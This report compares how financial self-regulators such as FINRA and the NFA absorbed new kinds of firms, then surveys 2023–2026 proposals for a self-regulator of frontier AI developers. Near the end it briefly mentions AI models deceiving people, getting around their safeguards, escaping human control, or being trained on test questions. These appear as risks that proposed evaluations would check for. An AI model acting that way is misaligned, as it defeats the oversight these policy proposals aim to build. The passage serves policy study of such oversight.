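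Robinhood imposed the restriction because its clearinghouse demanded more collateral. Share trades then took two days to settle, and the clearinghouse guaranteed them in the meantime. It required a deposit from each broker in case the broker failed before settlement, and the deposit rose with the size and volatility of the broker's unpaid purchases. Robinhood's customers were nearly all buying the same few stocks. Vlad Tenev, the firm's chief executive, told a House committee that the clearinghouse had asked for about $3 billion more that morning, then waived most of the extra charge. Robinhood paid about $737 million. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, Robinhood (2021) described the restriction as temporary and consistent with its commitment to customers.

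FINRA could act on only part of this. It could check that Robinhood met its net capital requirement, and Robinhood said it had. It could also require the firm to supervise its clearing technology, which developed severe delays that month under the surge in trading. In the 2025 case, more than four years later, FINRA punished the firm for failing to do so.

FINRA's rules did not govern the size of the deposit, which the clearinghouse set under its own rules and the SEC's supervision. Net capital rules did not require a broker to keep enough cash for customers to keep buying through a frenzy, and a broker may generally refuse orders. FINRA's rules on recommendations did not cover the stock lists and notifications that may have drawn in more customers, unless these amounted to recommending a trade. The most direct fix came from the SEC, which cut the settlement period from two days to one in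 May 2024. This reduced the amount of unpaid trading that a clearinghouse has to guarantee.

### Attempts to regulate design

Massachusetts was the first to challenge the app's design. Its securities regulator filed a complaint against Robinhood in December 2020 over gamification and lax approval of options accounts. In January 2024, Robinhood agreed to change some of its engagement practices and pay $7.5 million, which also settled a matter about a data breach.

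FINRA began by asking members with game-like apps, in its February 2021 annual report on examinations, to consider whether any feature amounted to a recommendation. This suggested that FINRA might reinterpret the old rule, but it did not go on to say which features counted as recommendations. In August 2021 the SEC asked the public for information on digital engagement practices, including notifications, games and marketing aimed at particular groups.

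In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on what it called predictive data analytics. The rule would have covered almost any interaction with an investor in which a firm used technology to predict, guide or direct investing behaviour, rather than only recommendations. A firm would have had to look for conflicts of interest in that technology and eliminate or neutralize, not just disclose, any that put its own interest ahead of the investor's.

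Suppose a broker's app tests two notifications, and customers who get the second trade 20% more options, which earn the broker more than shares do. The software then sends the second to everyone. If neither notification suggests a particular trade, the broker has probably made no recommendation and so owes no best-interest duty. Under the proposal, the broker would have had to find out whether the software was putting the broker's revenue ahead of customers' interests and, if so, remove that effect.

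Opponents objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to cover a simple spreadsheet, which was a good reason to narrow the rule. They also argued that investors routinely accept conflicts once they know about them. That argument is weaker for an app that learns by experiment, because a customer cannot do much with a warning that a notification was tested for profitability. The SEC never adopted a narrower version, and in June 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others.

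FINRA could have proposed its own rule on app design, but it would have needed approval from the SEC, which was first writing and then abandoning a rule itself. So more than five years after the SEC's 2021 inquiry, neither body has a rule specifically on app design.

### Paid promoters

FINRA had more success with influencers, people with large social media followings whom brokers pay for promotion. It treated a paid post as the broker's own advertisement, so the post had to comply with Rule 2210, and the broker sometimes had to approve it in advance. FINRA also applied Rule 2210 to crypto promotions.

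FINRA fined M1 Finance $850,000 over its social media influencer program, whose promoters had brought in thousands of new accounts, according to GRIP's *Social media influencer program leads to $850k fine by FINRA*. Webull paid $1.6 million over posts by its promoters, one of whom told day traders "you're on your way to being a millionaire", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FINRA Obtains $1.6M Settlement Over Influencer Posts*. Webull had not approved the posts beforehand, and some promoters had not made clear that they were advertising. A similar case against Public Investing covered posts from January 2020 to at least September 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA penalizes another broker dealer for social media miscues*. Robinhood's 2025 settlement also covered promoters.

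FINRA's authority here comes from payment by a member. FINRA generally has no authority over someone who praises a stock for free or for money from a non-member company. This limit matters more as people take investment ideas from social media. Free Writings' *FINRA Publishes Report on Social Media‑Influenced Investing* (2025) summarizes FINRA's finding that a growing number of investors, especially younger ones, say such content directly affects their decisions.

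### Access and ordinary marketing

Brokers reply that the apps opened the market to people whom older firms had neglected. Before October 2019, the large discount brokers charged around $5 a trade, or 5% of a $100 investment. They dropped those charges under pressure from Robinhood, so people who never opened a Robinhood account benefited too. In a letter to FINRA, Robinhood (2025) cited the rise in new investors and complained that FINRA "has moved slowly" in modernizing its rules.

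The evidence on how these investors fared is mixed. Ivo Welch, in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* (2022), found that Robinhood customers as a group bought during the March 2020 crash instead of panicking, and that a portfolio built from their typical holdings did well between mid-2018 and mid-2020. This is consistent with the poor returns on the stocks they rushed into, which made up only part of their holdings. The SEC's estimate of $34.1 million in losses is harder to reconcile with the claim that trading was low-cost, but the losses fell mainly on larger orders. Someone buying a few shares probably still did better than they would have paying a $5 commission.

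The industry also argues that reminders, celebrations and lists of popular items are ordinary marketing, and that adults can decide for themselves what to buy. This is reasonable for ordinary share purchases but less convincing for options and trading with borrowed money, where FINRA already requires the broker to check that the product is appropriate for the customer before opening the account. A broker whose app steers approved customers towards options has a financial reason to approve as many people as possible.

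### The end of the day-trading rule

One FINRA rule did restrict frequent trading. The NASD and the New York Stock Exchange had introduced it in 2001 after the collapse of internet stocks, according to Ynetnews' *SEC approves overhaul of day trading rules*. A customer who bought and sold the same security within a day four or more times in five business days generally became a "pattern day trader" and had to keep at least $25,000 in a margin account or trade less often.

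Brokers and customers had complained for years that the day-trading limit was outdated. FINRA opened a review in October 2024, and the SEC approved a replacement on April 14, 2026, a decision "cheered by retail brokers", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Approves Plan Removing Day-Trading Limit for Investors* (2026). The replacement took effect on June 4, but FINRA lets firms phase it in until October 20, 2027 (FINRA, 2026).

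The new rule limits how much risk a customer takes during the day relative to the money in the account. FINRA normally requires equity of at least 25% of the value of shares held on margin, so a customer with $5,000 can buy $20,000 of shares without a shortfall. If the customer buys $24,000, the requirement is $6,000 and the account is $1,000 short. The broker must require the customer to cover the shortfall as promptly as possible. A customer who makes a practice of not doing so, and leaves a shortfall unpaid after five business days, generally cannot borrow more for 90 days or until the money arrives.

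This matches the lending risk much better than a count of trades, because one enormous trade can be more dangerous than four tiny ones. It also suits app-based brokers, whose software can block a trade that would cause a shortfall. But FINRA does not require them to block it, and lets a firm calculate the shortfall once, at the end of the day, when the customer may already have lost the money.

The old day-trading rule also stopped customers with small accounts from trading constantly, though this effect was probably unintended by 2026. That limit is gone, and brokers still earn money on each order. In *Webull Rockets 13% on Record Quarter as Day-Trader Rule Change Fuels Volume*, Moadel (2026) attributes much of Webull's record quarter to existing customers trading more, rather than to an influx of new accounts. Heavier trading is to be expected after the change, and it does not show whether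 those customers made or lost money.

### Prediction markets in the same app

Brokers' apps now also offer event contracts, which pay $1 if a particular event happens, such as a team winning a match, and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 60%. As with crypto, customers see these contracts beside shares but deal with another company. According to the disclosures on Robinhood's *Comment Letters* page, accounts at its derivatives company are not covered by the compensation scheme that protects securities customers.

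Robinhood's derivatives company is a futures broker, so the NFA supervises it under the CFTC, and the exchange that lists the contracts polices trading on its own market. FINRA is not involved, and its rule on seeking the best market for an order covers securities, not these contracts, even though two exchanges may offer contracts on the same match at different prices. *Robinhood expands prediction markets despite legal uncertainty* (Bomey, 2026) reported a deal between Robinhood and Crypto.com in September. *Robinhood Plans to Shift Prediction Flow to Rothera and OG.com* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that Robinhood plans to send most of its customers' prediction trades to Crypto.com's OG.com and to Rothera by early 2027. Rothera is a joint venture between Robinhood and the trading firm Susquehanna, built on the former LedgerX, the FTX subsidiary that stayed solvent. The conflict of interest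 resembles the one in the 2019 case, except that the broker now part-owns a destination for its orders.

The CFTC had no power to write rules for currency dealers when they joined the NFA, but it has that power over event contracts and has been using it quickly. On October 9, 2026, it proposed to define contracts on sport, politics, culture and weather as swaps, a type of derivative under its authority, and to exclude casino-style bets. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Line Between a Market and a House*, explains that the distinction depends on who sets the price. On December 3 the CFTC proposed strict rules on advertising to retail customers. The next day it replaced blanket bans on certain event contracts with a two-step public interest test, according to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*.

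In September the CFTC also made it easier for other companies to offer the contracts by widening relief for "passive software" firms that build prediction markets into their apps (Holloway 2026, *CFTC Eases Rules For Prediction Markets In Apps*). If the relief exempts such a firm from registering as a broker, the firm does not have to join the NFA, even though its app may be the only part of the business that a customer sees.

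### AI assistants

In March 2025, Robinhood announced Cortex, an AI assistant designed to explain why a stock had moved and help customers turn a view about its price into a possible options trade. FINRA had told members in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A broker therefore has to supervise what its assistant tells customers, just as it supervises its advertisements.

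An assistant may also reintroduce the recommendations that app design had avoided. A list of popular stocks is the same for everyone, but an assistant that knows a customer's holdings and names an investment in answer to a question comes close to sending the tailored message that the NASD described in 2001. Explaining a price move probably doesn't count as a recommendation. Proposing a particular options trade is much harder to distinguish from what a salesperson does, even if the customer supplied the idea.

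Customers can also ask a general-purpose chatbot what to buy and then place the order in their broker's app. The chatbot's maker is usually not a FINRA member, and the broker has not recommended anything, so FINRA would generally treat the trade as the customer's own idea.

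## What the cases show when set side by side

Currency dealers, American crypto firms, Japanese crypto exchanges and app-based brokers all had businesses that the people who wrote older financial rules did not foresee. The table below compares how quickly their supervisors responded. The lag in each case is the number of years from the first public warning that existing rules did not fit the business to the day the first rule written for it took effect. Rules written by either the SRO or its supervising agency count.

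| | Currency dealers | American crypto firms | Japanese crypto exchanges | App-based brokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public warning | December 2000: Congress legislates on forex sales to households | July 2018: FINRA asks members to report crypto plans | January 2018: Coincheck theft | December 2020: Massachusetts complaint over gamification |
| First tailored rule | December 2003: NFA rules on deposits, capital and supervision | April 2021: SEC terms for crypto-only brokers | October 2018: the association's own rules | None on app design by December 2026 |
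| Lag | 3.0 years | 2.8 years | 0.7 years | 6.0 years so far |
| First major penalty | By 2005: NFA emergency actions | None known over custody | None known from the association | June 2021: $57 million fine |
| Source of legal authority | Congress, in 2000 and 2008 | The SEC for tokens that are securities, nobody for the rest | Parliament, in 2016 and 2019 | Securities law already in force |
| Response | Special rules, then a new registration category | Old rules, then a separate class | A separate SRO | Old rules, some of them reinterpreted |
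| Firms that did not fit | Reworded their contracts or switched to metals | Waited for approval, or sold tokens through non-members | From 2020, had to follow equivalent rules to register | Had to join, but kept most of their design features |

The starting dates are judgements, and other reasonable choices would reorder the first three columns. The forex lag is about seven years if measured from the 1996 court ruling after which fraud grew rapidly, but less than six months if measured from mid-2003, when the NFA's president publicly described the gap in its rules. The American crypto lag falls to 1.8 years if it starts with the 2019 custody statement, and rises to 4.9 if it ends when FINRA approved the first firm. Japan's lag grows to about two years if it starts with the 2016 law. The lags therefore depend too much on the choice of dates to rank the SROs by speed. Only the last column is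 unaffected, because there is no rule on app design.

A short lag does not guarantee good supervision either. Thieves robbed the exchange Zaif during Japan's nine-month lag, and the American terms of 2021 were so narrow that only two firms ever registered under them. An SRO can also act without a new rule, as FINRA did when it imposed its largest penalty ever, on Robinhood, under rules that predated apps.

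### Failures at familiar firms

These delays would matter less if SROs supervised their founding members just as badly. PFGBest is a good test because it was a futures broker that held customers' deposits, the kind of firm the NFA had supervised since 1982. In July 2012 it told NFA auditors that it held more than $220 million for customers. It actually held about $5.1 million, according to a CFTC complaint (2012). Fox Business' *Peregrine Financial's ex-CEO sentenced to 50 years in jail* reports that its owner, Russell Wasendorf, had been faking bank statements for nearly 20 years.

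The NFA hired a consultancy, Berkeley Research Group, to review its audits of the firm back to 1995. In its summary of the results, the National Futures Association (2013) stressed that its auditors had carried out the required steps competently, that Wasendorf's forgeries were convincing, and that no customer had complained and no insider had come forward. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a futures broker's blog post hostile to the NFA, lists findings that the summary left out:

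- Of the 23 NFA staff who had audited PFGBest, 18 had come straight from college. One person whom the consultants interviewed called the audits "essentially a paper exercise".
- In May 2011 a bank employee confirmed a balance of only about $7 million. The supervisor in the field did not compare it with the firm's own documents, and the junior auditor accepted a "corrected" copy without question.
- Wasendorf had put more than $69 million into a firm that lost over $12 million between 2000 and 2011, and the auditors did not escalate this to the NFA's directors.

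Both accounts can be true, because an auditor can complete every step of a checklist without asking whether the documents are real. Forged bank confirmations also deceived PFGBest's outside accountant, and the CFTC (2013) found that the accountant's audits had not met its standards.

The fraud ended when the NFA began getting bank confirmations electronically, which left Wasendorf no paper to forge. The NFA's chairman credited its auditors. RCM Alternatives disputes this, citing an NFA director's account that Bank of America had refused to handle paper confirmations after 2008. The NFA and CME Group, which runs the big Chicago futures exchanges, have since set up a system that collects daily balances from all banks holding futures customers' money and compares them with the brokers' reports. A fairly cheap technical change closed a gap that years of audits had left open.

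FINRA's failures over Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford look similar at first. Both men ran Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, and both owned brokers that belonged to FINRA. A committee of FINRA's public governors reviewed the examinations of both brokers (FINRA 2009). It put investors' losses to Madoff at an estimated $64 billion and Stanford's sales of fraudulent certificates of deposit at $7.2 billion. Almost three years before PFGBest collapsed, the committee criticized FINRA's almost total reliance on data from the firms and recommended checking some of it with independent auditors and banks.

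But Madoff committed his fraud as an investment adviser managing clients' money, a business that FINRA had no power to supervise because advisers answer to the SEC or the states. He kept that business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts, and told FINRA that his firm had no customer accounts. From 2006, a database of advisers that FINRA ran for the SEC contained evidence that this was false, but FINRA's examiners had no direct access to the firm's entries. SEC examiners had more authority but also missed the fraud. The SEC's (2009) review of its own Madoff examinations found that its staff had not obtained independent trading data and would probably have discovered the fictitious trades if they had.

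Stanford's case resembles the crypto cases more closely. His brokerage firm sold certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, received credible warnings from at least five sources. An anonymous insider wrote of "a massive Ponzi scheme", but an analyst concluded that bank deposits were not securities, recorded that the NASD had no jurisdiction and passed the letter to the SEC. The Dallas staff who examined Stanford's firm did not see the letter until 2009.

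In 2005 the lead examiner in Dallas noticed that the bank paid the broker 3% of each deposit every year, when in his experience a referral earned $50 at most. That July the SEC sent a five-page letter explaining why the returns were implausible. An enforcement lawyer in Dallas still doubted that the certificates were securities, and the office cut its investigation short and fined the firm $10,000 for its advertising. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and $7.2 billion when the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009.

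Doubt about jurisdiction was not a good reason for the staff to stop. A foreign bank's certificate can be a security, depending on how well the foreign regulator protects depositors, and the SEC thought these were. The committee also pointed out that Stanford was a director of the broker, so FINRA could have questioned him personally. The staff treated uncertainty about the certificates' legal category as a lack of power to act, and an SRO can easily make the same mistake with any unfamiliar product.

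So PFGBest is the only clear failure at a familiar firm doing familiar business. The NFA had the authority, the right rule and regular audits, but it failed to detect a lie. Stanford and Madoff held ordinary broker's licences, but the harm came from a product or business at or beyond the edge of FINRA's jurisdiction. An SRO that handled only its founding members' usual business would still miss some frauds. Better checking could fix many of those failures, but it can't fix failures in a business that the SRO cannot inspect.

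### What government audits measure

The size of these losses does not show whether SROs fail newcomers more often. FINRA oversaw 4,895 brokers at the end of 2008, while the NFA had 31 currency dealers in 2005. A fair comparison therefore needs rates, such as the share of serious violations that examiners miss at each kind of firm. Government audits of SROs are the obvious source for these rates.

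The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. One of these audits covered 69 SEC reviews of FINRA (InvestmentNews, *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*, 2021). According to GAO's *SEC Could Take Further Actions to Help Achieve Its FINRA Oversight Goals* (2021), the SEC's reviews typically found deficiencies, but the SEC's measures of its own performance fell short of leading practice. The SEC adopted new performance measures in 2022.

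One measure described in GAO's *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) concerns findings on which FINRA agrees to take corrective action. It shows how cooperative FINRA is, but not how many frauds its examiners miss. Of the 21 inspections that the SEC began between 2021 and 2023, nine dealt with FINRA's transparency, five with its examinations and examiners, and two with how effective its rules were. The audit omits the SEC's specific findings because the SEC considers them sensitive.

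The SEC holds some of the evidence needed to calculate a rate. Its examiners visit some of the same brokers as FINRA's, and refer cases in which they find problems that FINRA may have missed. Sorting those cases by type of firm would give a rough comparison between newcomers and others, though a biased one, because the SEC picks firms partly for their risk. The CFTC has also audited the NFA. Its *Review of the FCM and IB Financial and Sales Practice Compliance Program* (1998), the fourth CFTC report on NFA programs in about four years, examined how the NFA had designed and carried out its supervision of futures brokers.

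### Swap dealers

Some newcomers, such as swap dealers, have caused less trouble. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for one that follows the market. Banks and other large trading firms sell swaps to companies and funds, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put most of this business under the CFTC. The CFTC's *Registration of Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2012) then required the dealers to join a registered futures association, and the NFA is the only one. The first dealers registered at the end of that year, and by October 2016 there were 104, about half of them based abroad.

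*NFA's Swap Dealer Examinations* (Bernstein and Martin, 2016) explains how the NFA phased in its examinations. From the summer of 2014 the NFA looked only at the compliance officers of American dealers. From 2015 it moved on to how dealers managed risk and guarded against fraud and manipulation. Several dealers could not reconstruct their trades from their records, and some had not properly tested their risk controls each year. Dealers also redacted documents they gave examiners, calling the passages privileged, irrelevant or commercially secret. The NFA said it would accept redactions only to protect confidential bank supervision material, and only after the bank regulator had refused permission to share it.

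The start was orderly but slow. Nearly four years after the first registrations, all 104 dealers were still only provisionally registered. In January 2016 the CFTC let the NFA accept a signed statement that a dealer had corrected its policies, instead of reviewing the corrected documents before moving on.

The NFA had to learn something new when it began to review the mathematical models that swap dealers use to calculate margin. Margin is the collateral that two parties to a swap must give each other when no clearinghouse guarantees the swap. A dealer can calculate the amount from a standard table or use its own model, which usually produces a smaller figure. The CFTC let the NFA approve those models, but only for dealers that have no bank regulator. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators set the margin rules for the big banks. The NFA's process began with exploratory discussions,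 followed by a formal submission, a review and a decision.

Dealers can also use models to calculate how much capital they need, and the NFA may approve these too if its process is comparable to the CFTC's. CFTC staff compared the two processes in the *Swap Dealer Capital Model Determination Letter* (2021) and noted "no material differences". The NFA's questionnaires covered how a dealer built each model, what data it used, who in the firm was responsible for it and how well its predictions had matched results.

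The last of these checks lets a regulator supervise experts without fully matching their skill. Suppose a model estimates that a dealer will lose no more than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed that amount two or three times. If they exceed it 12 times, the model understates the risk and the dealer needs more capital. The test works because markets produce a result every day. It is of little use for disasters too rare to appear in the data, so the NFA also asked how models performed under stress.

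The CFTC's letter is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its staff judged the NFA's written procedures before the NFA had much experience using them. The NFA also had less at stake than it did with currency dealers, since bank regulators were already monitoring the solvency of the banks among its new members.

### Crowdfunding portals

A crowdfunding portal is a website where small companies sell securities to the public, with limits on how much each can raise. A 2012 law allowed these sales and required portals to register with the SEC and join FINRA. The rules for regular brokers would have been expensive for such small businesses to follow, so FINRA wrote a separate set of seven short rules, which FINRA (2016) described as streamlined to match the portals' limited activity. FINRA decides on a portal's application within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer period, and the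 application fee was $2,700.

The rulebook could be short because Congress had removed much of the danger from the business. A portal may not give advice, solicit purchases, pay anyone for sales or handle investors' money, so it has no customer deposits to steal and no salespeople to supervise. By contrast, the law let in currency dealers, whose business was dangerous, before anyone had written rules for that business.

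Running a crowdfunding portal was illegal until May 16, 2016, so the public was not exposed while FINRA and the SEC wrote the rules. Companies that wanted to raise money had to wait more than three years, mostly because the SEC did not adopt its own crowdfunding regulation until October 2015. The SEC approved FINRA's rules three months later.

FINRA expelled a portal for the first time in December 2016, seven months after the market opened, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Expels First Crowdfunding Portal* (2016). The portal, UFP, had broken the rules between May and September. FINRA took longer to catch Wefunder, a portal it fined $1.4 million in 2022 because 39 offerings on its site had raised about $20 million more than the law allowed between 2016 and 2021. FINRA found the problem through its own examinations, although a portal's fundraising totals should be among the easier things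 to check.

### Testing the explanations

Five things might explain why some of these newcomers were easier to supervise than others: a law that forces them to join, a familiar kind of harm, enough money to hire experts, customers who complain, and a supervising agency ready to act.

Complaints seem to matter least. Swap dealers had few small customers to complain about them, but the NFA still found their weaknesses. The NASD had plenty of warnings about Stanford and did little with them. PFGBest's customers had no reason to complain because their statements looked normal. Complaints did reveal how badly currency dealers were behaving, but Congress still took until 2008 to close the gap that let other dealers avoid the NFA.

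The Robinhood case is the best evidence that familiar harms are easier to regulate. Over the same few years, FINRA punished the firm for familiar failings such as false account balances but brought no charges over the game-like features of its app. The firm, the SRO, the budget and the law were the same, so none of them can explain the difference. Familiarity did not help the NFA's auditors at PFGBest, where the harm was plain theft, because examiners still have to find an offence even when they have a rule to enforce. The NFA did manage to review swap dealers' models, though they were new to it, working from detailed CFTC requirements.

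The effect of money is harder to assess. Japan's association was short of staff and slow to screen tokens, but FINRA, by far the richest of these SROs, still has no rule on app design, and the NFA wrote its first forex rules on a small budget. Money seems to affect the quality of examinations more than whether or when rules are written, and the inexperience of the auditors who examined PFGBest fits that pattern.

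The clearest before-and-after evidence is for laws that force firms to join. Congress's 2008 act on retail forex stopped dealers from avoiding the NFA by rewording their contracts, while the SRO and the business stayed the same. But the act also gave the CFTC new powers and raised the capital minimum, so the change can't be credited to compulsory membership alone. Japan's exchanges joined their association while membership was still optional, but they had strong reasons to, because they needed the FSA's registration and Coincheck had just lost its customers' tokens.

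In all the American cases, the timing fits the explanation that SROs adapt when their overseeing agency is willing. This is partly because the law requires the agency to approve an SRO's rules, so a tailored rule can hardly appear while the agency is undecided. The NFA wrote its 2003 forex rules when the CFTC could not write any, but the CFTC supported them. FINRA's crypto applicants waited while the SEC decided its position on custody, and the SEC proposed and then dropped a rule covering app design.

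These cases don't let us separate the effect of a willing agency from that of a law that forces firms to join. The CFTC itself made swap dealers join the NFA. The same act of Congress that made portals join FINRA also gave the SEC power to write rules for them. Swap dealers could also afford expert supervision, which is a third possible explanation in their case. None of the six newcomers was forced by law to join an SRO while the agency opposed or ignored it, which is the kind of case we would need to tell the first two explanations apart.

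The choice of cases adds another bias, because trouble produces congressional hearings, settlements and news reports, while a newcomer that an SRO absorbs quietly leaves little public record. The four main cases therefore probably make newcomers look harder to supervise than they usually are. Swap dealers and portals were included because they went more smoothly, so they cannot show how often that happens. The cases are also not fully independent. Roth was the NFA's president during the forex problems, the PFGBest collapse and the arrival of the swap dealers, and the NFA may have handled swap dealers better partly because of what it had learned from the other two.

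## Proposals for a self-regulator of frontier AI developers, 2023 to December 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, had no SRO in December 2026. They had a voluntary forum and several competing plans for a stronger body, and three of the largest companies were reportedly working to set up their own.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and shared standards. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it, according to Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School.

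No law requires a developer to join the Forum, and no agency approves or enforces what it does. Thomas argued that this leaves developers unable to resist competitive pressure. A company that spends two extra months testing a model loses customers to a rival that skipped the tests, even if both would rather have tested. He cited Anthropic, which had dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself alone, and OpenAI, which had cut the time it spent on testing before release. A rule that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of testing longer. Over-the-counter brokers asked Congress for much the same thing in the 1930s.

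### Certifiers and a liability shield

In 2025 Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposed that the government certify private governing bodies, which developers could choose to join in return for protection from lawsuits over harm done by their models. In Thomas's description of this model, one member's safety lapse could lead the government to decertify the whole body, ending every member's protection. Members would therefore have a reason to watch one another and to avoid a lax body.

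Nobody could block a release by a developer willing to do without the shield. Thomas also objected that the scheme allows bodies with only a few members, where peer pressure would be weak. A government might also hesitate to decertify a body, because that would punish members that had done nothing wrong. FINRA rarely expels firms, even though it can expel them one at a time.

SB 813, a California bill still pending in April 2026, takes a similar approach. A state commission would license "independent verification organizations", which could grant liability benefits to the developers they approved.

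### Thomas's first plan

In April 2026 Thomas proposed copying the supervised SRO from finance. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join the SRO. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO and have the final say over its rules and penalties. Members would fund the SRO through fees, and each would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors.

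In his example of how a rule might work, a developer's new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and, if the results are inadequate, add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the SRO does nothing, the agency could sue to suspend the model, provided Congress had given it enforcement powers like the SEC's.

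Such an SRO might have a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,200. Thomas thought this would make supervision easier, because a fraudster such as Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers. But Madoff ran his fraud through a business that FINRA had no power to inspect. Having few members makes supervision easier only for the parts of their business that the SRO is allowed to inspect.

### OpenAI: evaluation without a veto

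OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a plan in June 2026, and they disagreed about whether the industry should regulate itself. OpenAI published first, on June 2, the day after a White House executive order on frontier AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, rather than creating an industry-run regulator. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the law would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response. Congress would fund CAISI, and large developers would hire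 outside auditors every year.

OpenAI also wanted a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The long wait for crypto custody approvals shows why a developer would want this. But with such a deadline, an underfunded evaluator would let models through unexamined.

### Google: an industry-funded regulator

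Google's plan was the closest to the financial model. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced it on June 25 in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would oversee it, and independent directors would share the board with industry representatives. It could pay market salaries and obtain security clearances for its staff.

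A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggested a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used in training. It considered this a poor measure of danger and wanted to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

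At first the FARO would check procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, which sets out the risk levels it watches for and the safeguards each level triggers. An independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Walker's summary describes the audits as voluntary. Audits against common technical standards would come later. Google did not say that the FARO could stop a particular release.

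For the early audits, Google proposed giving auditors a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, in which developers summarize what their models can do. This would make audits consistent and protect trade secrets, but auditors would depend on documents written by the developers. The NFA's auditors completed the required steps at PFGBest but relied on documents that its owner had forged. An AI developer could make this kind of audit fail without forgery, by leaving worrying results out of the documents.

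### Anthropic: a regulator like the FAA

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to regulate AI like aircraft, citing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft designs in the United States. He argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, and he wanted a federal agency to have the power to block releases from the first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded body that starts with voluntary reviews.

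The company's own plan was more tentative than that analogy. Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and AI that automates research in ways that worsen the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any substantially riskier models they used only internally, and report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

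Each developer would also engage an independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and its unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish its own view of the risks. Anthropic worried that developers would shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggested pooled funding, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was judging.

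Anthropic offered several options for blocking unsafe models and accepted that lawmakers might start with a lighter approach. In one option, the agency could act only after specific failures, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of the danger, and it might have to win a lawsuit first. If an evaluator underestimated a risk, the agency could have no grounds to act. The FAA is not limited in this way when it decides whether to certify an aircraft.

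### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14. He proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Hassabis did not say which federal agency would supervise the body.

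The body would set minimum scores on benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the law would require a model to pass them before it could go on the American market. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other dangerous abilities, and check for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards.

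Hassabis expected the body to update its tests as often as every quarter. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would later write tests that developers could not see in advance. Otherwise a company could train its model on the test questions, and a good score would show little about how the model behaves elsewhere. An AI evaluator also has to devise tests for disasters that have not happened, whereas the NFA could check swap dealers' models against market results.

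The body could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the situation became serious enough. None of the financial SROs described above has had to do anything comparable.

Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, and told reporters that the heads of other leading labs agreed at a high level, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That schedule was possible for a voluntary body but very unlikely for a compulsory one. Japan's crypto exchanges needed nearly eight months to go from agreement to official recognition, under a law that already existed.

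### The designs compared

Thomas revised his plan on July 30 in response to the summer's proposals. The table uses the revised version, from *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, until a capability test replaces that figure | Developers of models that reach set benchmark scores | Developers of models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, at first | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP that also have high AI revenue or research spending |
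| Who supervises | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government, with no agency named | A new agency built from part of CAISI | A government agency, with no SRO in between |
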